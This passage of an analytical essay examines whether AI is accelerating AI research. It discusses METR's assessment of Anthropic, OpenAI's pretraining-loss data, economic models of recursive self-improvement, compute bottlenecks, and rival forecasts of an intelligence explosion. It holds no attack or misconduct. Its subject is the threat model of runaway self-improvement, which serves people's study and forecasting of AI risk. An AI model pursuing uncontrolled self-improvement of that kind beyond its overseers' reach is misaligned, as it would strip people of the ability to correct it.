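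The index has its own weaknesses. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated (the best models already answer most questions correctly), so they measure further gains poorly. They also consist mostly of tasks with clear answers, and METR is uncertain how well the results apply to less well-defined work, such as choosing what to investigate.

### Separating AI from compute and staff

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It calls this judgment substantially uncertain.

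An input can explain an acceleration only if it grows faster than it did before. If a company's training compute tripled every year both before and after October 2025, compute would contribute to progress in both periods but would not explain the speedup. METR examined Anthropic's compute data and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Earlier outside analysis could not settle this. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an article about the leap in scores from Mythos Preview, guessed that the model's training compute was roughly in line with the long-run trend. It also said that Anthropic's models in particular were possibly above trend, in which case the jump might be temporary.

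Staff growth is harder to rule out. Of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report, two mentioned hiring as a cause, and one of them thought it was the largest. dprkay guesses that the number of researchers working on capabilities is growing by 50% to 100% a year. Again, this explains an acceleration only if the company used to hire more slowly or recent recruits are unusually good. Another researcher favoured an explanation that Anthropic removed from the public version, except to say that it did not involve AI.

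Some of AI's contribution may come from distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's answers, rather than from research. dprkay suggests that Anthropic's mid-sized Opus models have improved so quickly partly because they could learn from Mythos. Distillation would raise their scores without making anyone better at finding new methods.

METR reviewed staff numbers, AI use and interviews but had no comparison group of similar researchers working without AI, so the 80% figure rests on judgment about what remains after considering other causes. Its reasons for the figure are redacted. METR thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, so AI's share over the whole year may have been lower than it is now.

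Even if AI contributed 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, progress was only about 1.6 times as fast as it would have been without AI. If the old pace is 1, the acceleration added 0.9, of which AI contributed 0.72. Without AI, the pace would have been 1.18, and 1.9 divided by 1.18 is about 1.6. With the estimate of 1.4 and the same share, the factor is about 1.3.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, so readers cannot check METR's finding that nothing obvious would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Midway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing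 power between safety and capabilities.

METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers saw signs that it might soon. Christiano's account predicts acceleration without full automation.

### Anthropic's own estimates

In April 2026, Anthropic attributed the gains behind Mythos Preview to human research rather than help from AI. By August, according to Benzinga (2026), its public risk report said AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic was less confident in that conclusion than before because its tests were saturating.

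The private version of the report was less definite than the public one. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also considered an overall speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

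The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold near that number. The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI plausibly accounts for the change. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed this early-warning threshold.

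Anthropic wrote in its filing to sell shares that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's public report that the company has already met it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Cotra also explains how staff could be many times as productive while progress only doubles. Suppose more training compute and better algorithms each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If the total doubles to four units and compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three. Researchers also need compute to test algorithms. If that compute and researchers' labour matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so tripling that progress requires nine times as much labour.

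Allowing for a smaller effect from AI, Cotra estimates that labour must have become four to nine times as productive to double the pace of progress. Sustaining that pace may now require labour to be about ten times as productive, because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally report that the newest internal models make them about 12 times as productive. On Cotra's assumptions, the fourfold productivity gain reported for Mythos Preview would have made total progress only 1.5 times as fast.

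This makes the large self-reports easier to reconcile with METR's estimate but does not confirm them, because the calculation assumes that AI caused the acceleration. If other causes contributed, smaller productivity gains from AI would be enough to explain it.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist reports a different kind of measure (Pachocki, 2026). It is how well the company's base models, before any reinforcement learning, predict code from OpenAI's own software. The code is a fixed set that the models did not train on.

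As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, the measure is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives each correct next token:

L = −(1/n) Σᵢ log pᵢ

A lower loss, L, means better prediction. The typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that a model assigns to the correct token is e^(−L). According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 (a probability of 37%) and GPT-4 about 0.91 (40%). A model with a loss of about 0.76 (47%) began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

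*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to pretraining loss data from 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Under standard scaling laws, each successive increase in compute by the same percentage lowers loss by less, so steady growth in compute should have slowed the decline.

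The ratio is so large partly because progress in the earlier period was so slow. Three and a half years at 0.022 a year add up to about 0.08, the same as the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's models became far more capable during those years, mostly through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Some of the change in 2026 may therefore come from OpenAI returning to pretraining after concentrating on other methods.

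Larger training runs could also explain part of the improvement. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which OpenAI did not publish. If recent models used ten times as much compute as their predecessors, much of the improvement could come from scale. If they used about the same amount, the learner must have become much more efficient.

The newer models may also have trained on more code. The test consists entirely of code, so this would lower the loss even if the models became no better at predicting other text. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. This was too early to explain a break in 2026, but losses under different tokenizers are comparable only after a correction, because predicting a long token is harder than predicting half of it. It is unclear whether OpenAI made this correction.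 The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small.

OpenAI's record therefore shows that pretraining improved much faster in 2026, but not how much AI contributed. Pachocki expects an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics. He thinks it could conceivably begin in 2027, so he evidently does not think the fall in loss during 2026 was part of it.

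### One doubling or a rising pace

AI progress has sped up before without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds no acceleration on one test, WeirdML V2, which lets models submit code only five times and gives them no outside tools. Companies had not focused reinforcement learning on such conditions, so the faster pace may have depended on where they directed their training.

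A new method can speed up progress temporarily. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggested that rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning was doing this. Once reinforcement learning caught up with pretraining, the trend would return to its old pace, less than a year ahead of where it would otherwise have been. METR's comparison period for Anthropic began in March 2024, so most of it already included the faster progress of the reasoning-model era. The newer acceleration came on top of that, but it could still have a one-time cause.

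The main question for takeoff is whether the pace will keep rising, and a single year of data is poor evidence on this. The table gives three simplified histories that start in October 2025, before which the pace was 15 index points a year. In the third, the pace rises steadily to 45 points a year by the end of the first year and 75 by the end of the second.

| Points gained since October 2025 | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
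|---|---|---|---|
| One jump of 15 points, then the old pace | 22.5 | 30 | 45 |
| The pace doubles once | 15 | 30 | 60 |
| The pace keeps rising | 11 | 30 | 90 |

All three give the same total after a year. METR's data are evidence against a jump with no other change, but it is harder to tell a single doubling of the pace from a steady rise. Those two differ by less than 4 points halfway through the year, while Epoch's 2025 estimate for Gemini 3 Pro alone had a range of almost 7 points (151.5 to 158.4). dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and has only recently reached 2 times, but nobody can establish that from so few models.

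A second year would clearly separate these histories if the tests were hard enough to measure the gains. Identifying the cause would also require companies to publish growth figures for their research staff, training compute and experiment compute alongside the scores. If staff and both kinds of compute kept growing at their old rates while progress sped up further, AI would become a much more likely explanation.

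Companies could also measure algorithmic efficiency directly by training models to the same loss every few months and recording the compute used, with a fixed tokenizer and tests that cover more than code. A one-time change of method would produce a burst of compute savings that then faded. If AI is driving the acceleration, savings should come faster each time staff adopt a better model, after a delay while they learn to use it and train its successor.

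An AI company could produce the most direct evidence by running an experiment on its own research teams. It could choose at random which teams received a new model first, give every team the same computing budget, and compare how much their changes improved identical training runs. Repeating this with each new model would show whether the advantage from early access was growing. The comparison would be less reliable if teams shared discoveries, and a company trying to stay ahead of competitors may not want to withhold its best model from half of its researchers.

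## Whether the gains compound

Suppose AI systems do the research that makes AI training more efficient, and each doubling of algorithmic efficiency improves them enough to double the speed of research. The first doubling takes 12 months. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes 12 × 1.5 / 2 = 9 months and the third takes 6.75. Each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so an endless series of them would fit into 48 months. If each doubling instead needs three times as much work, the first three take 12, 18 and 27 months.

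| Work per doubling, compared with the last | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 12 months | 9 | 6.75 | 5.1 |
| 2 times | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 times | 12 months | 18 | 27 | 40.5 |

AI doubles the speed of research at every step in all three rows. By the fourth doubling in the bottom row, researchers work eight times as fast as at the start, yet progress is less than a third as fast. Researchers can therefore truthfully report that AI has made them several times as productive even while progress slows.

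### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn this balance between faster research and harder problems into a condition on three quantities. Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency, C for the capability of AI models, and R for research effort, which combines human labour, AI labour and the compute that researchers use for experiments. With constant exponents, a simple version of their model is:

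dA/dt = Rᵐ Aⁿ, where R = Cᵘ and C = Aᵛ

The exponent m sets how much faster progress gets with more effort. If n is below 1, each further percentage gain in efficiency is harder to find than the last. The other two exponents are elasticities: a 1% rise in capability adds u% to research effort, and a 1% rise in efficiency adds v% to capability. Substituting the second and third equations into the first gives

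dA/dt = A^(n + m·u·v)

This is the growth equation from the debate over Yudkowsky's argument, and growth is faster than exponential when the exponent exceeds 1. If n is below 1, that is the same as

m/(1 − n) × u × v > 1

The first term, m/(1 − n), is the return to research. u × v is 1 in the opening example, because each doubling of efficiency doubles research effort. When m is 1, the return to research is 1.71 in the top row, 1 in the middle row and 0.63 in the bottom row.

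The condition treats human staff and compute as constant. The elasticities can change as AI improves, so a loop that meets the condition this year may fail to meet it next year.

### A calibration from September 2026

Cunningham and colleagues then put numbers into the condition.

If research effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, the extra effort must just offset the rising difficulty. The return to research is then efficiency's growth rate divided by effort's. One estimate is that both tripled every year, which gives a return of ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

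The capability measure C is based on the Epoch Capabilities Index and defined so that each additional point on the index multiplies C by e, about 2.72. Across past models, the elasticity of C with respect to training compute was about 6.5. If doubling efficiency is as good as doubling compute, it adds 6.5 × ln 2, or about 4.5, points to the index.

The middle term is the hardest. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread over 16 points, that is ln 4 / 16, or about 9% per point. The product is therefore

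1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.59

For the product to reach 1, the middle term would have to be 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so at that value, switching to Opus 4.8 from Opus 4.7 would have added about 15% to Anthropic's research effort.

At 0.59, each doubling of efficiency raises research effort about 1.5 times, but the next doubling needs twice the effort. If the first doubling took 12 months, the next two would take about 16 and 21 months. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself but seemed to be getting stronger. In a note for METR, two of the nine economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

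### How the answer depends on the inputs

Estimates of how fast people have improved algorithms vary widely. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to pretrain a model to a given level fell to a third each year, and the calibration uses this figure. For the whole training process, Parker Whitfill and colleagues estimated in 2025 that efficiency grew by a factor of 3.5 a year, while Ho estimated in 2026 that it grew by a factor of 10. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that pretraining efficiency grew by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models and 1.5 for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues collect all these figures. The table shows the result each would give if the rest of the calibration stayed the same.

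| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Return to research | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, small models | 1.5 times | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Gundlach, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Ho, 2024 | 3 times | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Whitfill, 2025 | 3.5 times | 1.14 | 0.67 |
| Ho, 2026 | 10 times | 2.10 | 1.23 |

So the choice between published estimates is enough to move the product from far below the threshold to above it.

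Growth in research effort is also uncertain. The staff figures include people who do no research, and nobody outside the companies knows how they divide their spending between researchers, experiments and running AI agents. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort has grown much faster than threefold a year, the return to research is below 1 unless efficiency has also grown faster.

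The 9% figure for the middle term is probably too high for the period it covers. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain behind it is very likely an overestimate. Staff also reported that gain for Mythos Preview, whereas the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. A twofold gain, the top of the range in METR's 2026 survey of technical workers, would give 4% per point. People's labour is also only part of research effort, so doubling their productivity does not double the effort. However, 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did.

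One can also estimate the middle term from how much extra computing power a better model is worth. Older research implies that one more index point is worth roughly 15–30% more compute for running AI researchers. If companies divide their spending efficiently, the middle term equals this figure multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to running AI. To reach the 15% threshold, that share would have to be about half if the figure is 30%, while even a share of 100% would barely be enough if it is 15%. But the older research used a different set of tasks and older models.

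The third term, 6.5, is based on the assumption that a more efficient algorithm is as good as more compute. That assumption fails if new methods work well only in very large training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

In a 2020 study, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that fields from agriculture to semiconductors needed more and more research effort to keep improving at the same rate. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a 2024 study by Ege Erdil and colleagues and a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson found the same for software and AI algorithms. In the notation above, these findings mean that n is below 1, so a team of constant size would make slower and slower progress.

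That does not settle whether AI researchers would. If efficient algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, research effort grows with efficiency, and the condition becomes n + m > 1, which is easier to meet than n > 1. Erdil and colleagues found it possible that research meets this condition, but their evidence was imperfect and varied between fields.

Whether research is getting harder also depends on whether we count all the work or only the human work. Sunehag points out that the total computation behind each improvement can rise while the human effort falls. If human effort was limiting the pace, progress speeds up despite the increase in total work per advance.

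Diminishing returns also limit the effect of a single boost. Suppose research effort and efficiency have both been tripling every year, and a new AI model suddenly triples effort, which then resumes growing at its old rate. In the simplest version of the model with a return of 1 (m = 1, n = 0), progress is at first three times as fast as before. It slows to 1.6 times the old pace after six months and 1.3 times after a year, because researchers have used up the easier ideas sooner. Efficiency ends up three times as high as it would have been, but the pace returns to normal. Effort would have to grow ninefold a year to sustain twice the old pace, at which efficiency also grows ninefold a year.

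### The dispute over compute

An AI company could soon have far more research labour than people could ever supply, but its researchers would still need compute to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, ask how well labour can substitute for compute.

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily labour can replace compute. When σ is above 1, more labour can make up for a lack of compute, for instance because better researchers design smaller or more informative experiments. When σ is below 1, extra labour soon adds little without more compute. The table shows research effort as labour multiplies and compute stays constant, assuming both start with equal weight.

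| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times the effort | 1.98 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 times the effort | 10 | 32 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times the effort | 35 | 330 |

Whitfill and Wu work out when an AI that can replace human researchers would set off an explosion with a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, the condition is n + m > 1. If σ is exactly 1, the exponent m counts only in proportion to labour's weight. If σ is below 1, the condition is n > 1, which is harder to meet and implies that a constant team of people could have produced an explosion without AI. They consider that fairly implausible, so whether AI could set off an explosion depends on σ.

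One estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, is based on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as compute became much cheaper relative to salaries between 2014 and 2024. If companies switch heavily to whichever input gets cheaper, the two must be good substitutes. The estimate was σ = 2.58.

But researchers may need experiments at close to the scale of the best models, and those models have grown enormously. The compute cost of such an experiment rose faster than salaries. When Whitfill and Wu reran their analysis with compute measured in these experiments, they got σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more large experiments.

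The same 27 data points therefore support opposite answers. Whitfill and Wu consider their data better suited to the first version. But they also point out that accounting for the size of training runs changed the estimate completely, which should not have happened if that version were correct.

The second version also has a serious weakness. The companies do not publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments a company can run constant, and they warn that this estimate could be badly wrong. Josh You of Epoch AI later estimated that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The error would matter little if the true ratio had stayed the same, but nobody outside the companies knows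 whether it did.

People who doubt the bottleneck reply that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. If a run one-thousandth the size predicts the full-scale result, a company can run a thousand times as many tests. A fixed advantage like this does not change Whitfill and Wu's conditions. But if AI kept getting better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones, the number of useful experiments would grow without more chips.

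The final training runs could also be a bottleneck. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, capability equals the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where T is training compute. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. This could explain Gundlach and colleagues' finding that algorithms improved fastest at large scale. Another explanation, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that researchers developed methods for large runs because they expected to have more compute every year. If compute stopped growing, they might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do.

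Evidence from 2026 rules out only the most extreme compute bottleneck. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in pace without faster growth in training compute, so extra labour cannot be nearly useless if AI caused the change. He finds it more plausible that compute would cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, but a doubling is too small to test this.

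### Growth spurts

AI helps with some parts of AI development more than others, which can produce a rapid acceleration that then stops. Suppose training a model has two stages that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only the second. Each round of research halves the compute the second stage uses.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for both stages | 100 | 75 | 62.5 | 56.25 |
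| Gain in overall efficiency | | 33% | 20% | 11% |

If AI improves only one half of the job, total efficiency can at most double, however good the AI gets at that half. Progress speeds up again only if AI learns to improve the other half.

A ceiling also limits how far gains can compound. If training code already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed, nobody can make it more than twice as fast. AlphaEvolve's gains on Google's kernels are limited in this way, while better architectures and training methods have raised efficiency by orders of magnitude. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes little compute, as in speeding up code, and least where it takes a large training run, as in testing a new architecture. If they are right, AI will first accelerate the work that has the least room for improvement.

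METR compared spending on agents and on people in the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model quickly, and saw signs that the agents' gains ran out early. Human labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. Agents found their first improvements for much less, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. The agents' results come from a single run, in a competition where people had already made most of the easy improvements.

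Some of the acceleration in 2026 could be a spurt caused by people. After METR's report on Anthropic came out, the commentator nostalgebraist observed in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, that OpenAI and Anthropic had each sped up about twofold, once, at different times. OpenAI's change came in 2024 with its first reasoning models, when coding agents were too weak to explain it. Anthropic's came in late 2025. If coding agents had caused the second change on top of the first, one might expect the best models to be improving at four times the original pace, but they are not. Anthropic may have scaled up reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

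A similar explanation may apply to OpenAI's pretraining loss, which Cotra and Denain found has fallen seven times as fast since early 2026. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research, and then quickly trained larger models on compute it already had. gw does not claim to know this, but thinks other explanations should have to improve on it.

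A backlog can be used only once, so if these explanations are right, the pace at both companies should fall back, or at least stop rising, unless something else sustains it.

### Narrow and broad capability

The loop requires AI to be good at improving AI, but not at running a hospital or negotiating a contract, so Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capability, which feeds back into better algorithms, from broad capability, which determines AI's effect on the economy. Only narrow capability enters the condition for algorithmic progress to accelerate. Algorithms could therefore improve faster and faster while AI's usefulness elsewhere grew at an ordinary pace.

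Acceleration could stay mostly within AI research if work in other fields depends on data that better algorithms cannot supply. A company can measure a faster training run within minutes, but it may take years to learn whether a business strategy was good, and each case provides only one example. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, though they would expect it to reach other fields where results are easy to check, such as mathematics and software. It could spread further if a narrow system discovered, for example, a way for models to learn new jobs from very few examples.

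Recent forecasts depend heavily on this step. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI will surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that by the end of that year AI will match or exceed top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. People who expect AI to take much longer to match experts everywhere often accept that AI research will become automated. They dispute how quickly that automation would lead to AI matching experts in other fields, and METR's report contains no evidence about this.

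Broad capability also matters to the loop because customers pay for it. The revenue buys chips and data, which improve models and bring in more revenue. When Cunningham and colleagues add these economic loops to the model, the loops' strength adds to that of the research loop. With the research loop at 0.59, the economic loops would need to contribute only another 0.41 for progress to accelerate. The researchers expect the economic loops to be slower, and nobody has good estimates of their strength. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

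### Extrapolating from the acceleration at Anthropic

METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled, mostly because of AI. Cotra concludes from this that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Anthropic's models gained about 30 index points in the past 12 months. If the next 30 points came at twice that pace, and the pace doubled again after every 30 points, successive 30-point gains would take 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on. Even an endless series of these gains would take only 12 months in total.

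The extrapolation assumes that AI caused most of the acceleration. Tadepalli doubts this because METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in compute for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more experimental compute. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, doubling the growth of experimental compute would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI helped no more than before.

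Tadepalli also thinks staff greatly overstate that help. If AI really made every researcher seven times as fast, he calculates, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to giving up its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its compute, to use the latest models instead of GPT-5.2. By the same calculation, this implies that the latest models make them about 1.3 times as fast as they were with GPT-5.2. The total help from AI must be larger, since GPT-5.2 was already useful, but the gain since GPT-5.2 is more relevant to an acceleration that began in late 2025.

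In Greenblatt's model, a labour gain of that size makes overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. Together with the extra experimental compute, it would account for a speed-up of about 1.4 times. That matches the METR estimate that includes models from all developers, but is well below METR's main estimate of 1.9.

The extrapolation also depends on how much a gain in labour productivity speeds up progress. Cotra estimates that doubling the pace of progress takes a four- to ninefold gain. Redwood Research guesses about fivefold. Anthropic once estimated about 40-fold, roughly ten times the fourfold gain its staff had reported. If Anthropic was right, a 12-fold gain would make progress only about 1.6 times as fast.

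Most importantly, AI's help has to keep growing fast enough, since Cotra expects the number of human researchers to grow only at roughly its old rate. Staff at Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview in April and a gain of about 12-fold in October. At the recent trend of 29 points a year, Anthropic's models gained about 14.5 points in those six months. Productivity and capability both rose much faster than before, so the threefold rise in productivity comes to about 8% per point, almost the same as the 9% in the September calibration and only about half the 15% threshold.

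This calculation treats Anthropic's version of the index as equivalent to Epoch's and relies on informal polls that staff answered with emoji. It still suggests that the large self-reported gains are not enough to show that the loop has passed the threshold. That would require evidence of a higher return to research. If the return is 2 instead of 1, the threshold falls to 7.7% per point, and an 8% rise in research effort per point would pass it.

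Davidson reaches a similar position by examining each link in the loop. He now thinks that gains in capability add much more research labour than he had expected. Because of compute, he has changed his mind only slightly about how far labour can raise total effort. He has changed it a bit more about how much progress a given effort produces. He argues that if progress has sped up, at least one link must be stronger than he thought, unless hiring or experimental compute also grew faster. He considers an intelligence explosion more likely than before but says it "could still go either way".

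### What Yudkowsky, Christiano, Hanson and Chollet would predict

If each doubling of efficiency makes the next one twice as hard, a product of 1 keeps the pace steady. The table shows how far other values speed up or slow down the pace, assuming the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Product of the three terms | First three doublings, in months | Endless series |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 12, 16, 21 | Never finishes |
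| 0.9 | 12, 12.9, 13.8 | Never finishes |
| 1.1 | 12, 11.2, 10.4 | 15 years |
| 2 | 12, 6, 3 | 2 years |
| 3 | 12, 3, 0.75 | 16 months |

Yudkowsky's view requires the product to stay far above 1 through many short rounds. Values between 0.9 and 1.1 give years of change that people could follow, whereas he expected progress either to level off or to explode. A jump within weeks would require much shorter experiments. It would also require either that each index point add several times more research effort than the 15% threshold, or that the return to research be several times higher than 1. His view allows for weak feedback before the jump, so a product of 0.59 today is not evidence against it. A sudden rise in the middle term from one model to the next would support it.

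Christiano would expect the product to rise gradually and pass 1 without a visible jump. On his view, the gain per index point should rise slowly from one generation of models to the next, and the pace of progress should rise with it. That pace could double while the loop is still too weak to sustain itself.

Hanson's prediction depends less on the research loop than on the economic loops and how fast improvements spread between companies. He would expect rivals to stay close even as the whole industry speeds up. Tadepalli observes that Google DeepMind caught up on many public benchmarks in autumn 2026, although its internal models had seemed weaker than those of OpenAI and Anthropic. That would be surprising if a lead in internal models already determined which company progresses fastest.

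Chollet would expect the product to stay below 1, or to fall back whenever it rises, as compute, data or human judgement becomes the next bottleneck. The doubling at Anthropic would then be temporary. If staff and compute keep growing at current rates, the company's pace should drift back towards about 15 index points a year, even while its researchers report that each new model makes them more productive than the last one did.
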